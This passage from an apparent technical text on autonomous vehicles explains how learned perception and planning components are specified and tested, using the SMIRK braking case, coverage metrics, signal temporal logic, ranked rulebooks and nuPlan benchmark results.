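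EASA places machines that operate with a remote human or no human in a higher category, "advanced automation". Its proposed guidance for them, published in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, also covers reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Developers of autonomous drones therefore have draft guidance but no final European rules for this kind of AI.

### Scenarios, road experience and fleet data

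The W ends with testing before release. Christensen and colleagues would add a phase in which engineers monitor the system in service and use what they find to build the next version. They leave open how to fit such updates into certification, how much data to bring back from the aircraft, and what to do when an improved model needs new hardware.

Developers of road vehicles have more experience with this kind of loop. Lars Ullrich and colleagues compare three of these developers' processes in *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* and base a new V on them.

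Verification Validation Methods (VVM), a German research project, kept the V and organised it around scenarios. Engineers begin with a model of the ODD and break it down into scenarios with adjustable values. In one scenario, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van, with the walking speed and distance varied. They then specify how the vehicle should behave, taking account of law and social expectations. They also identify hazards and decide how to reduce them. After building the vehicle, they run the scenarios and assess the remaining risk. An explicit safety argument accompanies the whole process.

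This approach turns the endless variety of traffic into a test plan that a team can carry out. It suits planners well because they have to respond to speeds and distances. It suits learned perception less well because a scenario can specify a pedestrian's speed and position but leave out the clothing, glare or raindrops that determine whether the system detects the pedestrian. Ullrich and colleagues also object that the method is specific to driving, needs a scenario database and doesn't match how developers build AI systems.

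Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, puts more weight on the whole life of the vehicle. Its engineers identify hazards in three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Before deployment, they predict safety figures from simulation and road tests. Afterwards, they compare the predictions with what the taxis do. A mismatch can lead them to change the vehicle, the development process or both, so Ullrich and colleagues draw each round as two Vs in succession, one for the process and one for the product.

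Waymo's engineers also examine whether each safety argument is reasonable and whether the evidence for it is trustworthy. They can measure how good their tests were only by checking predictions against performance in service, once vehicles are carrying passengers. Ullrich and colleagues add that Waymo's process gives less guidance than the V on how to develop the product.

Tesla's data engine, as Ullrich and colleagues describe it, starts with the network and its data. Engineers train a first version and install it in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data but doesn't control the car. More than 200 triggers detect likely errors in the position, speed or acceleration that the network predicts for surrounding objects. One trigger might fire when a car ahead vanishes for a single frame. The cars collect these cases, software labels them automatically, and engineers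 add them to both the training data and the unit tests. They then retrain the network and put it back into shadow mode.

The data engine addresses a weakness of requirements written in advance, since the unit tests grow to include situations that no one listed at the start. Its triggers easily catch a detector whose output flickers, but they may miss one that never recognises a certain kind of object. The method also needs a large fleet that people are already driving, which the maker of a new delivery robot won't have. A network that works well in shadow mode still needs a safety argument before it can take control, and Ullrich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Tesla had published no information about that step.

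### The iterative data-based V

The iterative data-based V-model of Ullrich and colleagues combines VVM's consistent use of the ODD, Waymo's repeated cycles and Tesla's focus on data. Because few developers have a large fleet, it relies on simulation for most of its training data.

The left arm translates the ODD into data requirements in steps. For the shuttle bus, the system's ODD might include streets by day, dry or wet, at up to 30 km/h. A function-specific ODD narrows this to one module and adds what the module must do, such as detecting pedestrians within 20 metres under those conditions. A data-specific ODD then restates that requirement in terms of the data, such as images taken from the height of the shuttle's camera, with raindrops on the lens and pedestrians as small as 40 pixels.

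The data-specific ODD is mainly a handover document between the engineers who understand the shuttle and those who understand neural networks. The two groups use different terms, so part of a requirement can get lost between them. The team then specifies which data it has to generate and which kinds of network it may use, before it generates the data, chooses a network and trains it.

Keeping these specifications separate helps the team find the source of a failure. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses wheelchair users, and the cause lies in the data. The team works back through the documents:

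- If the plan for generating data includes wheelchair users but the data set contains none, the team has generated the data incorrectly.
- If the plan leaves them out but the data-specific ODD includes them, the plan is at fault.
- If the data-specific ODD leaves them out too, the team must correct it and then revise every later step.

A gap can also go back to the ODD for the specific function or for the whole shuttle. This procedure is more precise than an instruction to collect more data, but it works only after someone has noticed the failure.

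The right arm has five evaluation stages, each of them closer to ordinary use than the one before.

| Evaluation stage | Input | Does the output move the vehicle? | Faults it can newly expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| System evaluation | Simulated data held back from training | No | Failure to meet the requirements in the simulated conditions |
| Transfer evaluation | Real recordings held back from training | No | Errors caused by differences between simulated and real data |
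| Open-loop evaluation | Live sensor data in a real vehicle | No | Errors on live input that the recordings did not contain |
| Closed-loop evaluation | Live sensor data, for example on a proving ground | Yes | Errors that develop as the vehicle's own movement changes the scene |
| Field operation | Live sensor data in ordinary traffic | Yes | Situations that the requirements left out |

Between the system evaluation and the transfer evaluation, the team may adapt the network to real recordings. The earlier simulation results then come from a previous version of the network, so the team can't assume that they still hold. Monitoring continues after release, and if the team discovers a serious gap, it goes back to the ODD. Ullrich and colleagues compare this with what happened at Cruise, a US driverless taxi company, after one of its vehicles hit a pedestrian.

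The real data set covers only part of what the simulated one covers, partly because some situations, such as a child running in front of a shuttle, would be dangerous to stage. For some of the most dangerous cases, simulation may be the only evidence available before release. Ullrich and colleagues argue that simulated data can reveal unforeseen dangers early, because a team can generate conditions that no vehicle has yet met. However, those conditions can only be new combinations of things the simulator already contains.

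The new V also hasn't been tried in practice. Ullrich and colleagues sketch how it would apply to motorway driving at three levels (the complete stack, the perception module and a single lidar detector), but describe the example as academic. They deliberately leave out the safety argument and the acceptance criteria so that the process can suit many kinds of machine, and they acknowledge that following it doesn't by itself make a system safe. A team could complete all five evaluations and still have no justification for the passing scores it chose.

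### Methods that require a safety argument

AMLAS, the University of York method that the SMIRK researchers used, covers the part that Ullrich and colleagues leave open. In the first two of its six stages, the team defines the learned component's role in the safety of the whole system and derives safety requirements for the component. The other four stages cover data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team writes an argument that its work is adequate and attaches the evidence.

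The sequence resembles the W, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources for the draft aviation standard. The main strength of AMLAS is its written argument, because a reviewer can challenge a particular step. If the team claims that its images represent all pedestrians on the route, the reviewer can ask for the evidence. The answer still depends on expert judgement, since the MLEAP researchers found no tool that could establish whether such a claim is true. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the team also needs a wider safety case for the vehicle.

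The International Organization for Standardization has published two documents that supplement ISO 26262 for road vehicles. One of them, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers AI components that produce inadequate outputs, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian against low sun, as well as those with software or hardware faults. Manufacturers are expected to derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage data sets throughout their life, monitor the system in use and assemble an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

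ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating whole vehicles that drive themselves within an ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over. Neither document sets a general figure for how often a detector may miss a pedestrian, so each manufacturer has to derive one from the hazards of its own vehicle and defend it.

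## What can a unit test of learned perception show?

A manufacturer that has set a limit on missed pedestrians must find out whether its detector stays within that limit. Testers first run the perception module alone on recorded or simulated sensor data. The module consists of a trained model and the ordinary code around it, and the two need different tests.

### The code around the model

SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, combines ordinary code with trained models. Its Python code calculates the time to a collision, sends camera images to the models, checks their output against simple rules (for instance, that pedestrians can't be in midair) and applies the brakes. One trained model detects pedestrians. Another, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that don't resemble the training images.

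Testers can treat the Python code like any other software because they can work out the right answers. The time to a collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so an object 30 metres ahead with a closing speed of 10 m/s is 3 seconds away. This is below SMIRK's limit of 4 seconds, so the code should call the detector. A tester would also try a closing speed of zero, which causes a division by zero if the code doesn't handle that case.

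It helps to run these tests first, because a bug in the code can look like poor training. If the code swaps the red and blue values of every pixel, nothing crashes, but the detector misses more pedestrians. The team might then spend weeks collecting new images when the fault is in one line of code.

The usual methods of unit testing don't carry over to the model itself. Salay and Czarnecki count 12 such methods in ISO 26262, three of which measure code coverage, the share of code the tests run. A single image already runs nearly all of a network's code, so coverage doesn't show how thorough the tests are. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) point out in *Safely Entering the Deep* that code reviews don't help either, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the hundreds of millions.

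*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) suggests treating tests of the trained model as the unit tests of a learned component. The SMIRK researchers use "unit testing" only for the Python code and call the rest "model testing".

### Scoring a detector on held-out images

The basic test of a model uses a held-out test set of labelled images that the developers have not used to train the model or to choose between versions. For SMIRK's final test, engineers who had not helped develop the model ran it on 208,884 such images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* also reports that the developers kept all the frames of a video sequence together when dividing the data, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a model could otherwise score well by memorising them.

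To score an image, testers compare the detector's box with the ground-truth box. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. SMIRK's testers required at least 0.5. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and equally tall. If one sits 10 pixels to the side of the other, the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6, and the detection counts as correct. At 20 pixels, the ratio is 20/60, or 0.33, and the detection counts as false, even though the detector has found the pedestrian.

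Two ratios then summarise the results:

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

recall = correct detections / (correct detections + missed pedestrians)

Within 80 metres, SMIRK's detector made 151,976 correct detections and 330 false ones, and missed 210 pedestrians. Its precision was 99.8% and its recall 99.9%.

The detector gives each box it draws around a possible pedestrian a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system ignores boxes below a cut-off that the team chooses. A lower cut-off means fewer misses but more false detections. The SMIRK team chose 0.448 to keep false detections under the required 0.1% of images, but the final test produced them in 0.21% of images. The anomaly detector cut that to 0.015%. It also rejected real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of images.

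The requirement allows 7%, so SMIRK still passed. Whether the trade-off was good depends on the vehicle. SMIRK assists a human driver, who can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do little about sudden, needless braking. A driverless shuttle has nobody to brake for a missed pedestrian, so the same trade-off could make it more dangerous.

Small differences in wording can also decide whether a component passes. One SMIRK requirement is that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one frame. The published results use a looser limit, which allows more misses in 3% of sequences. With the anomaly detector switched on, 2.3% of sequences had more misses, so the component meets the limit used in the results but not the one in the requirement.

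Standards leave many of these choices to manufacturers. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, called for at least the rates of missed objects and false detections but didn't prescribe how to test for them. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping was more specific and called for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' required field of view.

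Hoss and colleagues also distinguish between errors about an object's existence, its class and its state, such as its position or speed. Precision and recall mainly measure errors about existence. SMIRK's testers measured position separately, and the largest error was 12.8 cm, within the limit of 50 cm. Testing speed estimates would require sequences of frames.

### Results by condition

A detector can score well overall and still handle one group of images badly, so testers also sort the images by condition and score each group. The final test of SMIRK used three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker.

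| Images in SMIRK's final test | Number of images | Recall of the detector alone | Recall with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208,884 | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Woman | 69,291 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Road worker | 69,292 | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 69,301 | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Pedestrian partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 84.0% | 78.1% |

Recall is lowest for pedestrians who are only partly in the picture, such as someone just stepping into view. They appear in about 0.5% of the images, so they barely affect overall recall. Recall for the child was also low, but nearly all the misses were beyond 80 metres, outside the required range. Within 80 metres, it was 99.4% even with the anomaly detector.

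The anomaly detector raised the number of misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 54 to 2,600 for the road worker. Its training images showed three adults in casual or business clothes, so it probably treated work clothes as an anomaly. A team that looked only at overall recall would see a drop of 1.4 percentage points and might not learn that the road worker accounted for most of it.

For the shuttle bus, the groups would include night, rain and wheelchair users, and combinations of these. Each condition added to a combination leaves fewer examples to test on. Suppose a team records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, of which 20% are at night, 10% in rain and 1% with wheelchair users. If these conditions occur independently, only about two encounters would involve a wheelchair user on a rainy night. The team would have to seek out or stage more.

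### How many encounters without a miss are enough?

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians, and each encounter is an independent trial. The chance of *n* encounters without a miss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p*, testers ask how high it could be if a clean record still had a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

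*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. To support a limit of one missed pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, a team needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one pedestrian, the team needs about 4,700 encounters, and if it misses two, about 6,300. A limit of one in a million requires about three million encounters without a miss. The same arithmetic applies to accident-free mileage in acceptance testing.

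The limit holds only for the mix of encounters in the test. If 3,000 encounters without a miss include six wheelchair users, the detector could still miss up to 39% of wheelchair users, because a detector with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of detecting all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Successive video frames aren't independent trials. At 10 frames a second, a detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame will usually find the same person in the next, because the clothes, light and background have hardly changed. Misses repeat for the same reason. In SMIRK they also repeat by design, because once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system ignores it from then on. A camera at that frame rate records 3,000 frames in five minutes, but if each pedestrian appears in 25 frames, those five minutes contain only 120 encounters, and the upper limit is 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

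SMIRK's test set has 202,712 images of pedestrians from 1,848 simulated scenarios, about 110 images for each. If a detector missed nobody and every image counted as a trial, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.0015%. Counting each scenario as one trial raises the limit to 0.16%. Even that is too optimistic for a claim about pedestrians in general, because the scenarios contain only three figures. Counting each figure as one trial raises the limit to 63%. The researchers also laid out the scenarios on a regular grid instead of drawing them at random from traffic, so strictly speaking the formula doesn't apply.

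### Tests that need no labels

Labelling thousands of encounters is expensive, but a metamorphic test needs no labels. It checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. For example, a tester can run the detector on an image and then on its mirror image. The box should move to the mirrored position, and if it doesn't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

Early tools applied the method to networks that steer a car from camera images. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two of them. DeepTest transformed existing road images and checked the predicted steering angle, while DeepRoad used a generative network to add rain or snow. The rule works only if the altered image is realistic and the correct answer stays the same. Artificial snow may differ from real snow as a camera records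 it, and snow thick enough to hide a pedestrian should change the detector's answer. Experiments on human eyesight, such as those of Hu and colleagues, can help a team decide how much alteration is acceptable.

Another method that needs no labels is to compare the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong. But networks trained on the same images may share the same gaps and agree on a wrong answer.

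Robustness tests measure how much disturbance a model can withstand. A tester can add blur, noise or raindrops at random, or search for the most harmful change within a limit. The search, called an adversarial attack, looks for a change *δ* to the image *x* that solves

maximise *L*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no pixel changed by more than *ε*

where *h* is the model, *y* the correct answer and *L* a measure of how wrong the output is. An attack finds weaknesses that random noise would almost never hit. If it fails, though, a better attack might still succeed.

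Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that correct behaviour on ordinary and borderline inputs matters at least as much as resistance to attacks. This seems right for a shuttle, because raindrops and low sun will affect its camera every week, while pixel patterns designed to deceive it will appear only if somebody puts them there. Altered copies of an image don't increase *n* in the formula for clean encounters, because ten versions of one image still show one pedestrian.

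### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every possible input change within a stated limit. Suppose a neuron outputs the larger of 0 and 2*x* − *y*, where *x* and *y* are the brightness of two pixels. If *x* can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and *y* from 0.1 to 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the detector's confidence score is 0.3 plus 0.4 times this output, the score must lie between 0.50 and 0.74. With SMIRK's cut-off of 0.448, no change within these limits could make this tiny detector miss the pedestrian.

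In a larger network, such ranges become too wide. If a later neuron subtracts two equal values that each lie between 0.5 and 1.1, the true result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. After many layers, the range for the final score may include the cut-off, and the proof fails even if the detector is robust.

Exact methods avoid the problem by treating each neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases. For 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, although a solver can rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017, a Stanford team used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Those networks take five numbers as input, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state rules for whole regions of the input. Later tools use both ranges and separate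 cases. They have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to one image at a time.

SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters in 191 layers. Even a successful proof for a model of that size covers only the chosen image and images close to it. A proof that the detector finds every pedestrian would first need a complete definition of a pedestrian.

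### Neuron coverage

Because code coverage reveals so little about a trained model, researchers looked for a substitute inside the network. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons

Neuron coverage was based on the idea that an inactive neuron, like a line of code that no test has run, might contain an undiscovered error. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. The measure therefore seemed to show how much of a network remained untested.

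Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, one input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and notes that unusual behaviour can still turn up after coverage has reached 100%. The analogy with code coverage is also weak, because the same neurons contribute to right and wrong outputs, so activating one of them once tests very little.

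Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage leads to better tests. They modified two standard attack methods so that the altered images would activate more neurons, and built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

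The experiment counted successful attacks as defects, so it doesn't directly show how coverage relates to mistakes on ordinary road images. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making higher coverage the aim of testing, though they didn't call coverage useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives a plausible explanation for earlier, more favourable results: the tools that raised coverage were also searching for adversarial images, and that search probably found the errors.

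Other researchers refined the measure, for example by dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting how many sections the tests reach. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, tried six such measures on image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several of the refined measures with the number of faults that test sets found and concluded that coverage was a poor indicator of faults.

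Neural Coverage, a measure introduced in 2023, replaced thresholds with the spread of the neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. Kim and colleagues show that it can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors had dealt with this by ignoring any input that doesn't raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

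The debate has narrowed since then, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the connection between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models built as transformers, a design that many perception networks now share. In most cases, coverage tracked the variety of the test inputs, but inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. A team could reasonably use coverage to notice that its test images are too similar, but high coverage is very weak evidence that a detector is safe.

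Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how they respond to real or deliberately inserted faults. A team can check its own test set similarly by training faulty versions of its model and counting how many the tests expose. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, a standard set of test images exposed only 44 of 101 faulty versions of an image classifier.

### Which faults appear at this level?

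| Fault | Unit test that can expose it |
|---|---|
| A wrong calculation or swapped data in the surrounding code | Conventional tests with known answers |
| Frequent misses for a known group or condition | Held-out images sorted by condition |
| A safety filter that rejects real pedestrians | The same images with the filter on and off |
| A detection that disappears after a slight change in the image | Metamorphic and robustness tests, or a proof for that image |
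| Braking for objects that aren't pedestrians | Images with a wide range of other objects |

The last of these tests is hard to do well in a simulator. SMIRK's scenes contain only what the researchers put there, and the only objects they added besides pedestrians were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The final test included only the cubes and pyramids. The anomaly detector rejected them all, but that is little evidence that it would reject a dog or a litter bin.

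Unit tests can't expose a gap that the images and the labels share, such as a type of pedestrian that nobody thought to include. They also can't show how much a missed detection matters. Missing a pedestrian in one frame lowers recall by the same amount whether the pedestrian is 70 metres away on the pavement or 10 metres away in the road. Testers can give more weight to errors that would change the planner's decision, but only if they know how the planner responds.

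Recorded images also leave out the vehicle's own movement. In SMIRK's recordings, the car stands still while the pedestrian walks or runs. When a real vehicle brakes, its nose dips and the camera tilts toward the road. A correct detection that triggers braking can therefore change the view in which the detector has to find the pedestrian in later frames.

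## What can a unit test of a planner show?

A planner takes a list of objects and returns a path, so testers can run it without a camera or a detector. They give it a perfect description of a scene and judge the path it returns. For the shuttle, the description might contain a parked van blocking half the lane, a pedestrian on the pavement, the lane boundaries and the shuttle's speed. Testers can write such scenes by hand or take them from labelled recordings of real drives.

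A unit test can give the planner a perfect description of the scene, so if the planned path runs into a van, the detector didn't cause the error. Testers also have to supply how everyone will move next. They can assume that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, or they can use the movements that followed in the recording, though these give the planner information about the future that it won't have on the road.

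### What a test can assert about each kind of planner

A hand-written planner follows rules that programmers chose. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000 for following the car ahead, sets the acceleration in the form given by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*:

acceleration = *a* (1 − (*v* / *v*₀)ⁿ − (*s*₀ / *s*)²)

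Here *v* is the speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the distance to the car ahead and *s*₀ a safety margin. Suppose the programmers choose *a* = 1 m/s², *v*₀ = 10 m/s, *n* = 4 and *s*₀ = 10 metres. A car travelling at 5 m/s should then accelerate at 0.69 m/s² if the next car is 20 metres ahead, and brake at 3.06 m/s² if it is 5 metres ahead. A unit test can assert these numbers. Passing the test shows that the code matches the rule, but a car that follows the rule may still drive badly.

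Sampling-based planners, common in robot arms, pick random positions and connect them with short moves until a chain of moves reaches the goal. The path differs from run to run, so a test can't expect a particular path, but it can check that every returned path avoids the obstacles and respects the machine's turning circle, and measure how often the planner finds a path in time. Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) note in *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* that many of these planners will eventually find a path if one exists, but take a random amount of time to do so, and run forever if none exists. Every test therefore needs a time limit, and some test scenes should be completely blocked to check that the planner gives up and the machine stops.

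A learned planner gets its behaviour from recorded human driving or from trial and reward. The tester has no rule for calculating the right output and usually no guarantee to test against, so the test can check only the properties of the path. Some learned planners generate several candidate paths and select one, and the test has to assess the selected path. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) improved a planner's candidates without changing how it selected among them. The driving score of the best available candidate rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but that of the selected path fell from 89.82 to 89.64.

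### Many acceptable paths

A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether an output is correct. Oracles are hard to write for planners because more than one plan can be correct. The shuttle could pass the van with a gap of 1 metre or 1.3 metres, or wait behind it for a cyclist to go by. A test that accepts only one of these plans will fail a planner that chooses another.

Testers can instead define an envelope, a set of limits, and pass any path that stays within it. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a very simple one for a robot that both flies and rolls. A simulator runs the robot through a series of courses and marks it "stuck" if its planner finds no possible path, or "collided" if an obstacle comes within the robot's radius. For road vehicles, the oracle in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives a separate pass or fail for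 each safety property, performance property and traffic rule. Separate verdicts help developers make repairs by showing which requirement the planner failed, such as keeping enough distance from a pedestrian.

### Signal temporal logic

Limits on a path usually involve time, and everyday language is vague about time. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating rules about quantities that change over time. A rule that the shuttle must keep at least 2 metres from a pedestrian for four seconds looks like this:

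□[0, 4 s] (gap ≥ 2 m)

The square means "always". The logic also gives each recorded run a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. For this rule, the margin is the smallest value of the gap minus 2 metres:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Gap minus 2 m | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

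The margin is −0.4 metres, so the shuttle fails, and the table shows when. The result depends on how often the tester records the gap. With measurements only at 0, 2 and 4 seconds, the same run would pass with a margin of 0.4 metres.

A team that finds this rule too strict can allow brief lapses:

□[0, 4 s] (gap < 2 m → ◇[0, 1 s] gap ≥ 2 m)

The diamond means "at some point", so the rule now requires the shuttle to restore the gap within a second whenever it falls below 2 metres. The run in the table passes. A shuttle that never leaves the station could satisfy both formulas, so the team needs another rule, such as ◇[0, 20 s] (distance travelled ≥ 50 m). When rules are joined by "and", the combined margin is the lowest of the individual margins. Comparing them makes sense only if the team first puts metres, seconds and other units on a common scale.

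Margins also help testers look for failures. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses an optimiser to vary a scenario, for example by changing how another car accelerates, and search for the lowest margin. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for a gap of 2.1 metres as for one of 6 metres, even though the smaller gap is closer to failure. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) applies the same idea to ships and their traffic rules.

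An optimiser that searches for collisions can find some that no planner could avoid. If it can steer another car without restriction, it will eventually make that car ram the vehicle under test. Tuncali and colleagues suggest applying the no-collision rule only to stationary objects in such tests, or stating formally when the vehicle should be able to escape. Either choice changes what counts as a planner fault, so it belongs in the specification.

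### Ranked rules

Sometimes every available path breaks a rule. If the parked van leaves too little room, the shuttle must pass too close, cross the centre line or stay where it is. An oracle that requires all the rules at once fails every path, whether sensible or reckless.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a ranked set of rules used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule gives a path a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. A positive margin converts to a score of 0, and a margin of −0.4 converts to 0.4. To compare two paths, a tester looks at their scores on the most important rule and moves down the ranking only if those scores are equal.

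One of their examples has four paths around an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The highest-ranked rule is to get past the obstacle, and the lowest is to keep the path short. Path b is best if keeping in lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, and c is best if that order is reversed. Censi and colleagues also allow a team to leave those two rules unranked. Path c is then still better than d, which breaks the same rules and is longer, and all three are better than a. But neither b nor c ranks above the other, so a test based on this rulebook should accept either.

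*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines the two methods by writing each ranked rule in signal temporal logic, so that every path gets a list of margins in order of importance. These margins still only rank the paths. To get a pass-or-fail result, a tester can fail the planner if it chose a path when a better one was available. This test requires a good set of alternative paths.

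A strict ranking can also produce odd choices. If the 2-metre gap ranks above keeping in lane, the planner will choose a path that goes all the way across the opposite lane over one that leaves a gap of 1.99 metres. Other rankings are ethically contentious. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle, because collisions that are its fault rank as worse. They say that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set such priorities. A test can show that a planner follows its rulebook, but the ranking must be justified separately.

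### Closeness to a human's path

Recorded drives seem to provide an oracle with much less work. The recording already contains the path a human took, so a tester can measure how far the planner's path lies from it. This is an open-loop test, because the planner's output doesn't change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated vehicle follows the planned path, and the planner has to plan again from wherever the vehicle ends up.

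Dauner and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving that gives planners perfect object positions and a detailed map. The open-loop score reflects distance and heading errors over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers progress, comfort, speed limits and time to collision, and usually drops to zero if the vehicle causes a crash. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the test set has 1,118 scenarios.

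| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, other cars replay the recording | Closed-loop score, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-written | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the highest open-loop score of the five, yet its only inputs are the centre line of its route and its own recent motion. It can imitate a human well because people mostly follow their lane at a steady speed, but without information about other road users, it cannot detect that a car ahead has stopped.

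Open-loop and closed-loop scores also differ because errors accumulate only in closed loop. Each open-loop prediction starts from the human's position, so a small error doesn't carry over to the next prediction. In closed loop, each plan starts from where the planner's earlier errors have put the vehicle, and in one scenario PDM-Open eventually drove off the road. IDM stayed on the road in the same scenario but lost open-loop points for choosing a different lane from the human.

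The clearest evidence comes from a hybrid that Dauner and colleagues built. It uses PDM-Closed's path for the first two seconds and adds learned corrections after that. The simulated controller uses only the first two seconds, so the vehicle drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed alone, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

These results are weaker evidence that hand-written planners drive better than learned ones. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the nuPlan team, points out that the reacting cars also use a version of IDM, which may favour IDM as a planner. PDM-Closed also selects its paths with a formula much like the benchmark's score. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simulated traffic with more realistic cars, and learned planners clearly improved. *CaRL* (2025) reports closed-loop scores of 93.9 and 93.1 in nuPlan's two kinds of traffic, the first time a purely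 learned planner beat PDM-Closed in both.

But hand-written planners remain competitive. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods. The best scored 90.0 on the same nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic, compared with the 91.3 Look lists for CaRL. The best score reported in the CaRL paper is higher than 91.3.

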